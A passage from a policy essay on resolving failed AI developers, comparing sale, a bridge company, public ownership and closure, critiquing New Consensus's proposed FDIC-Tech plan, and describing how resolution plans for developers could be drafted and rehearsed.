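The right decision also depends on what went wrong. If the developer skipped a test or switched off a filter, a careful buyer might be able to run the same model safely. But a model that can help almost anyone carry out a devastating cyberattack would still be dangerous under a new owner.

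Unlawful training data is a third problem, and it has already come up at Character.AI. According to *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026), the states asked the court to exclude from the sale models trained on sensitive data. They cited earlier cases in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made companies destroy models built with improperly obtained data. Jones, who wants the court to pause the sale, points out that deleting the children's chats would not necessarily remove what the models had learned from them.

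### Sale, bridge company, public ownership or closure

| | Money for the reinsurer | Safety | Competition | National security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale to a rival | Probably the most, and soonest | Depends on the buyer | Fewer developers | Needs a check on foreign buyers |
| Bridge company | Could be higher, but running costs reduce it | The authority controls the models | Preserves a competitor for a time | Weights stay under public control |
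| Public ownership | Whatever the government pays | Less pressure to sell, but political pressure | Could add a public competitor | Weights stay in the country |
| Closure | Usually the least | Removes the model from use if every copy is secure | One developer fewer | Skilled staff may go abroad |

A rival can often pay the most because it already has the customers, chips and engineers to make use of the model. But the sale could leave a few companies in control of the most advanced AI, and a developer that expected to buy its competitors cheaply might welcome their accidents. The authority could prefer the best bid from a smaller company if it was only slightly below the rival's, and require any buyer to accept the same safety conditions.

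A bridge company gives the authority time to investigate before it sells. Jenner & Block, a law firm that worked for the court-appointed trustee of several software companies, says the trustee improved the businesses and sold one of them, Epic!, for $95.1 million. The court also fined people who had interfered with the businesses. This is the firm's account of its own success, but it shows that an outsider can run a software company well enough to sell it.

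AI models lose value quickly as better ones appear, so a bridge company for a developer should last only months. If a $9 billion business lost 5% of its value each month, waiting six months to sell it would cost $2.4 billion, before any operating losses. Creditors would be worse off if an investigation took that long and raised the price by only $1 billion, though the delay might still be worthwhile for safety.

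Closing a developer would waste less than it seems to. Leicht, in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, argues that other companies could reuse a failed developer's data centers, chips and staff much more easily than a bankrupt carmaker's factories. They would probably pay lower prices. But the Character.AI auction suggests that some of a developer's knowledge can be sold without its models. Disney's license covers training and safety code but no finished models or user data, and it accounts for 45% of the cash in the two deals. The price may partly reflect a legal dispute, since Disney also receives certain legal claims and had previously accused Character.AI of using Disney characters without permission.

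A short-lived bridge company followed by a supervised sale is the best of the four options for a developer whose other models are safe. Closure makes sense when the technology itself is dangerous, and public ownership makes sense when no acceptable private buyer exists.

### New Consensus's plan for failed developers

The published proposal closest to an FDIC for AI developers is *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, a policy report from the think tank New Consensus. It argues that AI investment has become a bubble, that the losses will spread to banks when it bursts, and that the government should turn the failed companies into public institutions instead of bailing them out.

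A council of federal agency heads would designate companies in advance, looking for those that are large, hard to replace, closely tied to the financial system, and essential to services such as health care and energy. These companies would have to keep detailed technical documentation, place copies of their code with an outside custodian, and prepare to keep critical services running.

If a designated company was failing or likely to fail, a new agency called FDIC-Tech would take control. It could remove managers, run the business as a bridge company and stop anyone from deleting code, data or weights. It would take on the company's senior debt and own all of its equity. Existing shares and executives' stock options would become worthless. The agency could also recover bonuses, deferred pay and the proceeds of share sales from the five years before the failure, compared with two years under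 Title II.

A failed AI laboratory would become a nonprofit research institute modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Scientists, civil society, government and staff would have seats on its board. It would focus on safety research and models for public use, and give academic and nonprofit researchers access to model weights under safety rules. A failed data center company would become a public utility selling computing power, with discounts for universities and small businesses. A trust would manage users' data.

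Designated companies would pay premiums into a Digital Stability Fund, and the premiums would be higher for those with more debt, more dangerous models or worse safety records. A tax on advanced chips and large training runs would provide more money. The plan would also turn large banks that failed into public banks, financed by a 0.05% charge on the deposits of the biggest banks. New Consensus expects that charge to raise $15 billion to $20 billion a year, but raising that much would require $30 trillion to $40 trillion of deposits, more than all American banks hold.

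The plan addresses a different problem from AI reinsurance. It is triggered by financial failure, so it would not apply to a solvent developer that broke its safety conditions and caused a disaster. Its main aim is to keep services running, and it has no rule for paying people the company injured. Unsecured creditors are meant to take significant losses under the plan, so injured people, as unsecured creditors, could lose money while the government took over the debts owed to senior lenders.

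### The valuation rule and the strongest objections

New Consensus would forbid the government from paying market value for a failed developer. The price would be what its physical assets would sell for today, plus the value of patents and software that had already earned money, minus its debts. It would exclude future profits, brand value and goodwill.

The rule is meant to stop taxpayers from buying at bubble prices, and Character.AI's fall from $1 billion to about $52 million shows that the danger is real. But the rule can undervalue a good business that has run out of cash. Suppose a rival would pay $60 billion for a developer that owes $34 billion, as in the $20 billion accident. The rule values the developer at $18 billion before debts, with $12 billion for its physical assets and $6 billion for its proven software. Its shareholders would get nothing, and the reinsurer, ranking as an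 ordinary creditor, would recover $6.3 billion of the $19 billion it is owed. A sale to the rival would repay the reinsurer in full and leave $26 billion for the shareholders.

So the rule could protect the public as buyer but hurt it as reinsurer. Like any law that cancels shares with real value, it would also face constitutional challenges. And it measures AI models badly. A finished model that cost billions to train would count for nothing if the developer had not yet sold access to it, while a model withdrawn after an accident might still count because of its past sales.

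An auction would test value better, and the government could match the highest acceptable bid. New Consensus could fairly reply that nobody would have money to bid in a general crash. In that case, an independent valuer could check the result afterwards, as in a European bank resolution.

The power to preserve models is useful but too broad. Investigators need an intact copy of the model that caused an accident, so a company should not be able to destroy it. New Consensus also wants to preserve models that the FTC would otherwise order destroyed because they were built on illegally gathered data, and to let researchers use them after "sanitizing" them. That assumes someone can reliably remove the harmful part. Giving more researchers the weights would also create more chances for theft. The law should distinguish keeping a sealed copy from running or sharing it.

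Public ownership also has practical problems. The institute could not carry out mass layoffs, and it would need to keep buying chips and paying competitive salaries. If the company had failed because it spent more than it earned, those costs could quickly exhaust the fund. Leicht doubts that politicians would support a bailout of an unpopular industry. New Consensus's plan would not rescue shareholders, the least popular part of a bailout, but voters might still object to financing the laboratory.

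The plan's best feature for an AI reinsurance scheme is that it designates companies in advance, so investors would know what could happen to their shares. The criteria would need to be broader, though, because a developer could build a very dangerous model without supplying any hospital or bank. The list should also include every company whose systems could cause losses large enough to reach the public reinsurer.

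### A developer's resolution plan and how to test it

Banks' living wills have mostly gone unused, partly because officials did not trust them in a panic. A developer's plan should be short enough for a stranger to use at midnight, and it should contain:

- a list of every important model, where its copies are and who can switch it off
- the company in the group that owns each model, chip and contract
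- the licenses and computing contracts, with suppliers' advance consent to a transfer
- essential customers and the service each could switch to
- the safety and security staff the receiver would need, with retention agreements already signed
- the source of each model's training data and any limits on its use
- enough cash or guaranteed credit to run essential services for about 90 days

Some of this is already practical. According to Jones, Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it had kept records of where each model's training data came from. Baker Donelson recommends agreements under which an outside custodian releases source code or weights when a supplier becomes insolvent. For a powerful model, the custodian's copy would be another target for thieves, so it should be encrypted, with the key divided between the developer, the custodian and the authority.

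The authority should then rehearse the plan. On a Friday evening, without warning, it could ask the developer to account for every copy of one model and replace all the access keys by midnight. It could move a few volunteer customers to an older model over the weekend. An outside team in a secure facility could try to start the model from the custodian's copy, using only the written instructions. If the team had to call the chief engineer, the plan would have failed, because in a real takeover that engineer might have resigned.

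Each exercise should produce results the authority can compare from year to year, such as the hours needed to find every copy and the share of essential customers who kept their service. A developer that did badly could pay a higher reinsurance premium until it passed. Real failures would be better practice, and Baker Donelson reports forecasts of unusually high failure rates among AI startups. The authority could therefore help run the bankruptcies of small companies before it had to take over a large one.
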